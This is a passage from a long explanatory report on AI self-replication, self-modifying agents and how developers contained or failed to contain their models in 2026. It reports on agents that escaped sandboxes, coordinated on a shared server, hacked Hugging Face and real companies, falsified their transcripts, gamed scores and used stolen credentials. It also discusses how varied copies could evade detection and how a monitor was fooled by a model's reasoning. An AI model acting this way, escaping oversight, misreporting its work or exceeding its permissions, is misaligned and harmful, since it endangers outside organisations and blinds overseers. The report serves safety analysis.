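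Air and colleagues draw this distinction themselves and mention two studies of whether models are inclined to copy themselves. A 2025 study found that more than half of the language models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of machines and were under pressure to keep a service running. A 2024 study found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that their developer planned to replace them. In both studies, the researchers created a situation in which copying would be useful and left a way to do it. The results are good evidence that a model can try to copy itself without a direct order, but they can't be used to estimate how often a model would do so in ordinary use.

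The refusals in Palisade's tests are also evidence about whether models are inclined to copy themselves. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 requests to break in and copy a model, and Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124. Counting refusals as failures lowers GPT-5.4's success rate from 33 to 15 per cent. It makes little difference for Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable of these models, which refused only 4 of 40. But a refusal may mean only that the request looked like a crime. A model trained to turn down suspicious requests could still copy itself without being asked, and a model that complies may have no tendency to do so.

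With an open-weight model, the holder's intentions matter more than the model's own inclination to spread, because anyone who has the weights can tell the model to spread and train it further if it refuses. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security experts said that people who use AI for attacks are the more immediate worry. They doubted that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could currently replicate, because of the computing resources it needs.

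A customer can ask a closed model to install some other model, as Palisade did, but can't give it access to its own weights. The closed model itself can spread only if someone inside the company helps or the model tries on its own initiative. Containment therefore depends on both the developer's security and the model's inclination to spread, which is the part researchers have measured least.

Developers' formal policies now give replication less weight than they once did. Anthropic's first policy made the ability to replicate autonomously one of the triggers for its ASL-3 safeguards. The 2024 version made it a checkpoint that did not by itself require those safeguards, and the February 2026 version removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved self-replication from the abilities it formally tracks to a research category, so a model's replication ability no longer determines whether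 OpenAI can release it. The companies may have good reasons, since replicating in a test doesn't by itself make a model dangerous. But Anthropic made its 2026 change in the same month that it released Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful model in Palisade's test.

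## What changes when a system can modify itself

When Palisade's Qwen models copied themselves, each copy ran on the same weights and scaffold as the original, so a test of one was a fair guide to the others. If a system also changes itself, a test of the original may be a poor guide to later versions. How much the system can change depends on what it can access and how much computing power it can use.

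### What each kind of change needs

| What the system changes | What it needs | Could an escaped copy do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Its notes and instructions | Permission to write to files that it will read later | Yes, wherever it can run |
| Its scaffold | Permission to edit and run the scaffold's code, and enough computing to test the result | Yes, though testing would be slow on weak machines |
| Its weights, through further training | The weights, training data, and chips with more memory than the model needs just to run | Yes for a small model with one good chip; a large model needs many |
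| Its successor | A very large number of chips, huge collections of data, and a part in a developer's research | Not at present costs |

A closed model can make the first two kinds of change while its weights stay secure. For example, a customer with an ordinary paid account can build a scaffold that lets the model edit the scaffold's own code.

Of the ways a system can modify itself, further training is the one that escape affects most. A closed model can't retrain itself from a customer's computer because its weights aren't there, but a copy that had escaped with its weights could try. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents ten hours on a single H100 chip to improve models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Renting the chip for that long costs up to $30, which gives an idea of the minimum cost. Companies use thousands of chip-hours for the same stage of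 training.

Building a successor from scratch, the largest kind of self-modification, takes far more computing power, so it is open mainly to systems that have not escaped. The 16 hidden chips in MIRI's treaty example would need about eight years to match the training run of DeepSeek-R1. A model that works inside a laboratory doesn't have to find any chips. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes an engineer who gave Claude access to a computing cluster where an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours.

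### A system that rewrites its own scaffold

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber once proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Nobody can produce such proofs for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and repeats four steps:

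1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent studies the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a coding test, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real software bugs, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On a second test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The language model behind the agents (Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench) never changed. The agents had improved their own tools for viewing and editing files, and had begun making several attempts at a problem and picking the best.

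Newer models have since scored close to full marks on SWE-bench, so the 50 per cent is no longer remarkable, but the size of the improvement still matters to anyone who tests models for dangerous abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19 per cent in the original scaffold and 59.5 per cent in the final one. The researchers had deliberately made the original very basic, so a developer with a good scaffold should expect a smaller gain.

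The system could not change the procedure for deciding what each agent should improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too. The new version improved about as much at coding as the old one, and it also worked on other tasks. Its score at predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper rose from 0 to 71 per cent, although the first agent scored 0 only because its answers were in the wrong format. A version of the old system adapted to the task by hand scored 59 per cent, which was not a statistically significant difference from 71.

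The agents gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. These improvements helped when the researchers moved the agents to a new subject, grading mathematics solutions. An operator who reviewed only the original code would not know about the memory.

Both systems make a new version, test it and then continue. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools in the middle of a task. That leaves no natural pause for someone to examine the new version.

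### A model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a model helps change its own weights. The model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it. A training program then uses the list to adjust the weights, and the updated model answers questions without seeing the passage. The researchers rewarded the lists that led to the best answers, so the model gradually learned to write better training material for itself.

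A model with 7 billion parameters answered 33.5 per cent of the questions correctly after training on the passages alone. Training on lists it wrote itself raised this to 39.7 per cent, and to 47 per cent after it learned to write better lists. Training on lists written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave 46.3 per cent.

A model with 1 billion parameters chose its own training settings for a set of visual puzzles. After it practised choosing them, its success rate rose from 20 to 72.5 per cent. That figure comes from only eight puzzles, which the researchers picked because a model of this size could solve them with the right settings.

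SEAL needs little computation by the standards of AI training. Each trial of a list took 30 to 45 seconds. The question-answering experiment used two rounds of 50 passages, with five lists per passage, so its 500 trials would take four to six hours if run one after another. The model supplied only the data and settings, and a program written by people decided how to update the weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that changes the scaffold, but it keeps much the same restriction.

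Rank and colleagues gave their agents more freedom. The agents found their own data, chose the methods and wrote the training code, but they trained small models, not themselves. The best agent in the original study, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the small models' average score from 7.5 to 23.2 per cent. The companies' own finished versions of those models scored 51.1 per cent.

*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 36.2 per cent by November. GLM-5.2 reached 39 per cent in a specialised scaffold and 31.7 per cent in an ordinary one. Because GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, no developer can now withdraw this ability.

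### Safety tests go out of date

The results of a safety test apply only to the version tested. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced about 40 new agents a week. If a thorough safety evaluation took a week, the system would have produced about 40 more agents by the time the results arrived.

The versions don't improve steadily either. Two ancestors of the best agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than the agents they came from, but their descendants later outscored every earlier agent. An evaluator who tested one of those two would have underestimated the later versions. Checking each proposed change in advance can't fully replace retesting, because the undecidability proof shows that no procedure can judge every program correctly.

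Further training can also make a model lose some of what it has already learned. When Zweiger and colleagues applied one update after another, the model slowly got worse at answering questions about earlier passages. They measured the loss of facts, not of safety training, but a developer would be unwise to assume that a model's refusals survive repeated retraining.

A system that selects changes by their test scores may also pick up unwanted behaviours. Zhang and colleagues warn that selection could amplify these from one generation to the next, though they found no harmful behaviour in their own agents. Some of Rank and colleagues' agents did break rules, by training the small model on the exam questions or handing in a finished model they had downloaded. Others found passwords for paid AI services and used them without permission to produce training data. An agent that does this while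 improving a model has gone beyond its operator's limits, even if it is not trying to escape.

### Copies stop looking alike

Security software often recognises a hostile program by its signature, such as a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Changing a single weight gives the file a different fingerprint. If escaped copies rewrote their scaffolds as well, defenders who had studied one copy might not recognise the next. The Toronto worm already varied its attacks from machine to machine, even though its model stayed the same. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive also differed, and sometimes built the same tool in quite different ways.

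Some things are harder for a system to change, such as the large files and memory that a copy needs to run its own model. Light retraining like SEAL's stores its changes in a small extra file, so the main file's fingerprint would still match unless the system merged the two. The hidden mark that Brown and colleagues put into a model's weights also survived further training.

Self-modification is also risky for the system. Zhang and colleagues had to discard agents that had lost the ability to edit code. When they kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, one bad change made later improvements harder. An escaped copy would need backups and a reliable way to test itself, or it might disable itself. Varied copies could plausibly evolve to evade detection, but only if enough of them still work after modifying themselves.

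### When a model writes its developer's software

Code limits outgoing data, records who has opened a file and controls which programs may run, and models now write much of the code at AI companies. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single figures before February 2025. The company's leaders have estimated 90 per cent or more, counting experimental code. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Claude Code, the scaffold in which Claude does much of this work, had written about 90 per cent of its own code.

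Writing code is different from deciding what to build. Anthropic says that Claude still falls well short at choosing goals, and that people remain better at judging which problems matter and which results to trust.

All these numbers come from the company itself. The 80 per cent figure covers the whole codebase, and there is no separate figure for the software that guards the weights. Engineers still direct and review what Claude writes, so the figure doesn't mean that Claude controls 80 per cent of the software.

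But Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If people spent the same number of hours reviewing as before, each line would get an eighth as much attention. Anthropic says an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes too. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, which makes it useful alongside human review but not good enough to replace it.

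None of this requires a model with bad intentions. A mistake in the program that enforces an egress limit would leave the same gap as sabotage. But a model that was trying to escape would have an unusual advantage over a human thief, because changing the developer's software would be its normal work.

### Keeping some parts fixed

The main countermeasures all put something beyond the system's reach. For example, a developer can cryptographically sign the system's weights and use machines that run only signed weights. This prevents unauthorised retraining inside the laboratory, but it would not have prevented anything the Darwin Gödel Machine did, because that system changed only its scaffold. Signing also has no effect on a stolen server, where the escaped system controls what runs. A developer who wants a model to keep learning from its work, as SEAL's designers do, would have to sign new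 weights constantly.

Requiring a person to approve every change to security software deals more directly with AI-written code. But someone has to decide which code counts as security software, and a change to an ordinary shared component could weaken a limit even though no one had labelled it a security change.

A hardware limit on outgoing data stays in force whatever software the model writes. But it restricts harmless and harmful answers alike, and replacing it takes much longer than correcting a program.

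Retesting at set intervals catches gradual change, but new versions go untested until the next round. A developer could instead retest after every significant change, but would have to define "significant", and a hundred small edits may each fall below the threshold while adding up to a large change. The notes an agent keeps for itself are harder to test, since it may rewrite them every day. Testers can try the model with many sets of notes, but not with every set it might write.

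Zhang and colleagues suggest giving a self-modifying system one part that it can't alter, which would evaluate the rest and be able to stop it. They also kept a record of every change, so that people could trace a fault and go back to an earlier version. But a fixed part gets in the way of improvement. *Hyperagents* made the earlier system's fixed procedure modifiable because it was holding the system back. Its main experiments kept the rules for testing agents and choosing parents fixed, but the paper also describes a first attempt at letting the system improve how it chooses parents. A company under competitive pressure would have the same reason to make one fixed part after another modifiable.

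### Has anyone shown a loop that sustains itself?

No one has demonstrated that self-modification leads to accelerating improvement, with each version building a better one faster than the last, though people often fear self-modification because they expect this. *Hyperagents* states that its results don't establish self-accelerating improvement, since the underlying model stayed frozen and the tasks were fixed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a whole laboratory of people and machines could form a self-improvement loop, even if no single AI rewrites itself. It also cautions that AI doing a growing share of the work doesn't prove that such a loop exists.

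Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what would prove it. They use three quantities:

- A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a given ability takes less computing to train;
- Ȧ is the rate at which research improves A;
- C is the capability of the AI systems.

An elasticity, written ε, is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. If human labour and computing power stay constant, progress speeds up by itself when

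ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term describes how past discoveries affect new ones. In most industries it is well below 1, because good ideas get harder to find. The second term describes the feedback loop through AI, in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which then find better algorithms.

From the available data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive to reach the threshold. They put the actual figure at about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, an 8-point gain, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, would double research productivity, but the threshold requires it to triple. A shortage of chips for experiments, good data or human judgement could also stall the loop.

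Judgement may be the hardest part of research to automate. Anthropic examined 129 cases where one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and its best model proposed a better next step 64 per cent of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, its models proposed a better step only about 20 per cent of the time. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's best model could solve only 8 per cent of a set of research problems that had held up the company's staff.

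The 9 per cent figure is rough because it rests on reports of how much faster AI makes engineers, which people tend to overestimate. But Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Their estimate is a good reason to doubt that a runaway process has begun, but it is less reassuring about containment. A single change to a scaffold can make a safety test obsolete, and a model can weaken its developer's security software without speeding up AI research. If the loop became self-sustaining, developers would have less and less time to test each version before the next one arrived. Outsiders might struggle to tell when this had happened, since Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running models for their own research.

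## How well closed developers have kept their systems in

By December 2026, no theft of a leading closed model's weights had become public. But that year, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers while their weights stayed in place. Separating such attacks from weight theft is useful because a developer can still switch off the attacking model if somebody notices.

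### Leaks and thefts

In February 2023 Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Meta could not get the weights back. In July it published the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

The French company Mistral had a similar leak. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that its answers closely resembled Mistral's. Within days Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an old model. The copy was compressed and carried a watermark.

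Both developers had already given the weights to outsiders, so better security on their own servers would not have prevented the leaks. We can learn little from these leaks about how well a company can guard weights that it never shares.

The known thefts from closed developers involved information about models, not the models themselves. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. According to the newspaper, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but not the public, partly because executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

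Linwei Ding, apparently the Google engineer in Thiergart's talk, spent about a year copying confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The case shows how long an insider can go unnoticed, but he copied documents, which are small. The traffic from copying terabytes of model weights would have been harder to hide.

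People also gained access to a closed model in 2026 without copying it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions that unauthorised users had reached Mythos, which Anthropic was offering only to selected customers.

### What the silence about thefts can show

No theft of a leading closed model is known, which is good evidence that none has leaked to the public. Miqu's users recognised its origin within days, and a more famous model would attract much more attention. The lack of known thefts is much weaker evidence that spies haven't stolen a model, because a government that had would have strong reasons to keep it secret. The victim might not notice, or might notice and say nothing, as OpenAI did for more than a year. California's reporting rule doesn't cover a theft that has hurt nobody.

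A lack of reported thefts is strong evidence that none happened only if a theft would probably become public. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30 per cent chance that some state has stolen a leading model. If nine in ten such thefts would become public, hearing of none should lower the estimate to about 4 per cent. If only one in five would, the estimate should fall only to about 26 per cent. The second case is probably closer to the truth, given what RAND's experts said about unreported state attacks.

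### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

AI companies test how well a model can hack before they release it, and they usually switch off some safeguards so that the results show its full ability. In July 2026, OpenAI began a large round of these tests using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. In its August technical report, OpenAI attributed most of what followed to a research model it had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

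Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed. Agents that made no progress began looking for ways to cheat. They could all reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and some found that they could leave messages for each other on it. On 8 July they used a previously unknown flaw in the server to get onto the internet.

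OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that, of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 had used the main message board and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those 1,200 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts test data as well as models.

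Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process data on Hugging Face's production servers. They also gained administrator-level control of a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from the first worker to administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

The roughly 700 agents that attacked the company seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they reasoned that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and they wanted to defeat that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built one.

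One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others warned newcomers away from information that might get them disqualified. Some took risks with their own tasks to learn something useful to the group. Testing a single agent in a sandbox does not test for this kind of coordination, so evaluators may have to test an enclosure against as many agents as will actually be running to know whether it will hold.

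The three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI for their investigation. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their text, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where their report notes it. They had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit.

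The two reports are hard to reconcile on tampering with records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, where the record showed a different command from the one the agent had run. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors finally see. The reports may be describing different records. Either way, an operator shouldn't rely on a transcript that the agent can alter.

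### Two months of warnings

The behaviour started well before July, and OpenAI had several chances to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. In order, they were:

- On 12 May an agent in a training run left the first message on the package server, asking others for a file that it needed.
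- On 26 May agents used the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test, and the people on call advised that the test need not stop.
- On 5 July, after the server had crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
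- On 8 July, about two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents were on the internet again.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, while investigating an alarm about agents interfering with OpenAI's systems. That was 55 days after its staff first saw agents reach the internet.

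OpenAI didn't know about the attack and so didn't stop it. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish.

The repair of 5 and 6 July failed partly because it dealt only with the server. The research model had been trained while the message board and the route to the internet were both available. OpenAI's later review found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for probing the systems around them, and that they did so more often as training went on. Staff could rebuild the server in a day, but the model had already learned to look for ways round obstacles, and it found another way out.

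### Anthropic's tests with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

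These models did not have to defeat an enclosure. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, the machines were in fact online. The models had instructions to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of hidden information, and they attacked real systems instead:

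- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target, and took login details. It also reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. All four of its runs recognised at some stage that the system was real, and all four continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed the package. One belonged to a security firm, and Claude used login details from that system to get further into the firm's network.
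- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Two of the organisations had not noticed the incidents until Anthropic told them. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July. A letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, complains that the incidents went undetected for about three months and that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught them.

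The true delay was longer. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found that its first search had missed a set of runs with internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

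Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models kept saying that everything around them was simulated. In a later assessment, Anthropic says it relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now also attributes the incidents to the models' biased reasoning (reading the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on) and their recklessness in pursuing the task.

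Its experiments support the new diagnosis. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from different stages of its run, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model's output acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but the model continued until the evidence was unmistakable. When they restarted the internal research model, most of its new runs continued the attack, so the original run may have stopped by luck.

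### A connection left open on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute also had an incident a few days after OpenAI's disclosure. It had deliberately given its agents internet access for a hacking test. Scientific American reports that the agents sent malicious files to real people, and that one tried to get its code into a project, but the human maintainer rejected it. The institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), dates the activity to 25 to 28 July and says that the attempts failed and, as far as the institute knows, harmed nobody.

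The institute ran the test 122 times with seven models. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs (about one run in 12). Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its hacking safeguards off, took the other two. The rate is far higher than Anthropic's, but every agent in the institute's test had an internet connection, whereas Anthropic's total includes runs that may have had none.

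This is also the case where the operator reacted fastest. AISI's general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic, and AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. A second testing organisation disclosed cases on the same day. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that some of the attempts succeeded. These were presumably among the second organisation's cases, since the attempts in AISI's case failed. A Meta model also hacked a real company during a safety test, according to The Next Web.

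### Open doors and broken ones

| Case | State of the enclosure | Who noticed first | Time until the operator knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Sealed, but agents got through it | Hugging Face | Nine days from the start of the attack |
| Anthropic, from January | Open by mistake | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to seven months |
| AISI, July | Open on purpose | AISI | A few days at most |

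The Next Web concludes from Anthropic's report that frontier models are not escaping, and that the real problem is poor control of the environments where companies test them without safeguards. This reasonably describes Anthropic's four incidents, which all happened in environments from the same supplier, but it doesn't fit OpenAI's. OpenAI's enclosure had weaknesses, such as a package server login that many agents shared, but it was closed, and the agents found flaws that neither OpenAI nor the server's maker knew about.

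A tester can deal with an open connection by checking every machine before a run, but no checklist covers a flaw that nobody has discovered, so the operator needs independent layers of the kind RAND recommends. OpenAI's sandbox had more than one control, but the package server let the agents bypass several of them.

A mistaken configuration can still be very dangerous. Mythos 5 did its damage without having to break through any barrier, but that made no difference to the security firm.

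### Did any model take its own weights?

None of the published accounts appears to describe a model moving or copying its own weights. Anthropic says Claude did not exfiltrate itself in any of the company's first three incidents, and describes the fourth as a break-in at outside systems. OpenAI's agents took login details, source code and test data from Hugging Face. Of the six ways out, all of these incidents belong to the one in which a model acts on outside systems while its weights stay where they are.

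On 19 July some of the agents gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research environment and access to the service that stores its passwords and keys. OpenAI doesn't mention model weights in its account of that episode. But the company locked down the research model's weights a few days later, moved the remaining copies into restricted storage and began changing the keys that protect them.

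In a smaller incident the same day, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. No model had replicated, and people had started both sets of agents. But the earlier agents had left the later ones a way in without needing any of the abilities that the staged replication tests measure.

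The weights stayed in, but as far as anyone can tell, none of these agents was trying to take them. The agents were trying to get a good score, and their own weights would not have helped with that. The incidents are therefore some evidence about what the models were inclined to do, but very little evidence about whether the security around the weights would have stopped a model that tried to take them.

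Outsiders have only recently begun to check how well closed developers contain their systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of the risk of "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without permission, inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### Pauses and repairs

OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym tests on 20 July, and five days later stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. In August it paused some other training for two weeks. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and later revealed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. According to Nolan (2026), Anthropic was the second of the leading AI companies to disclose such a pause.

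Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company changed. A new program watches for attempts to probe or leave a sandbox, blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards must now commit to several rules:

- By default, run every hacking test with no internet access, and verify this before each one.
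- Let the model try to escape first, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox.
- Confirm that each task can be solved.
- State what the model may and may not touch, as an instruction and not as a claim about its surroundings.
- Monitor the run as it happens, and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

The third rule addresses a situation common to several of these incidents, in which models got stuck on their tasks. OpenAI's agents had tasks that probably had no solution, and two of Anthropic's models looked elsewhere when they couldn't reach their intended target. Anthropic tested this further by training a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems much more readily than Anthropic's commercial models did.

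Since April, Anthropic had already reduced the number of accounts that could access systems holding model weights, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the July disclosures because the tests ran in someone else's environment. It admits that the earlier work had failed to cover evaluations, especially third-party ones.

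OpenAI's changes are similar. It now requires risky code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. It is also extending its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. If the monitor raises a serious alarm and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI calculates that the new monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face.

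Anthropic ran its own monitors on the old transcripts and found a weakness in monitors of this kind. One that read the models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted Mythos 5's persuasive argument that the environment was simulated. The programs that block actions as they happen did better.

The repairs were soon tested in practice. On 20 September, 25 days after OpenAI published its technical report, an agent in a training run got round the limits on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported that month. OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it had further safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

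No further breakout seems to have become public between October and December. That may mean the new safeguards are working, but Anthropic did not find a January incident until August, so it is too early to tell.

### How reassuring the record is

A defender of closed development can make a fair case from these events. Companies test models to find out what they will do before customers get them, and these tests achieved that. The models ran without the safeguards included in the commercial versions. OpenAI reports that using its ordinary product software and instructions can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during ExploitGym. The developers kept control of the weights, told the organisations they had harmed, and published unusually frank accounts. Newer models also behave better. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely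 harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and its successors did so about 30 per cent of the time.

Much of this is true, but "caught in testing" is generous. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and Anthropic began looking only because OpenAI had gone public. Without the first disclosure, both problems might have gone on for months. The tests also harmed outsiders who had never agreed to take part. A rate of 30 per cent is still alarming, and Anthropic warns that simulation results may not carry over to the real world.

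The concern about missing safeguards also applies to closed development, because researchers often need to measure or train a company's strongest models without the protections that customers' versions have. A closed-development regime would lengthen this period of internal use.

One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Whether it is the last depends partly on whether companies keep looking for incidents. A developer faces no public consequences for an incident that goes unreported, whereas Anthropic's thorough search turned up a fourth embarrassing case and led to a critical letter from Congress.

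The strongest evidence for the defenders is that OpenAI could still turn its model off, although doing so took some time. The company reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything using the research model's family, but on 29 July it found another, little-used version still running on its own machines.

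## Whether an escaped system could survive and be shut down

The version of its research model that OpenAI had overlooked was running on the company's own machines. Nobody is known to have had to track down a model that was copying itself across other people's machines. The evidence about how such a search would go is indirect, and comes from the cost of running a model, staged experiments, and the botnets that criminals already operate.

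### What an escaped copy needs

An escaped copy has to pay for or steal a machine that can run it. Qwen3.5-122B runs on two H100 chips, which Air and colleagues estimate rent for $5 to $8 an hour. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single A100, an older chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. To keep one copy running on rented chips, the smaller model would have to earn $24 to $48 a day and the larger one $120 to $192. Many freelancers earn that much, but the model would also have to find customers, get paid, and convince a cloud company that it was a genuine client.

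An escaped system can run on a stolen machine for free until the owner notices, and it can use the machine to make money. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which scientists linked to Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. But mining uses the same chips as the model, so a copy that mines to fund itself has less computing power for anything else.

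Some agents could avoid most of these costs by relying on an AI company's service instead of a model under their own control. The online discussion *Personality self replicators* uses that name for agents that spread this way. The company could close their accounts, but it would first have to identify them among all its other accounts.

The copies also have to multiply faster than people remove them. In November 2024 the evaluation group METR named this danger "rogue replication". Air and colleagues say METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. They also see two extra barriers for a system that spreads without being told to. It has to get its weights out of the developer's systems or recreate them, and the most capable models may need specialised hardware. They expect both barriers to weaken as small models improve.

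### Why large weights are hard to hide

Security specialists who looked at Palisade's experiment doubted that a copy would last long in a well-run network. Jamieson O'Reilly told The Guardian that sending 100 GB through a company's network at every break-in would be easy to notice. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that replicating a full language model is very different from copying a small worm.

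The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 GB, and Tom's Hardware reports that those of GLM-5.2 take up more than 1 TB. Uploading them at one gigabit a second, a common speed in offices, would take 16 minutes for Qwen3.5-122B and over two hours for GLM-5.2. On a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits a second, Qwen3.5-122B would take 13 hours and GLM-5.2 more than four and a half days.

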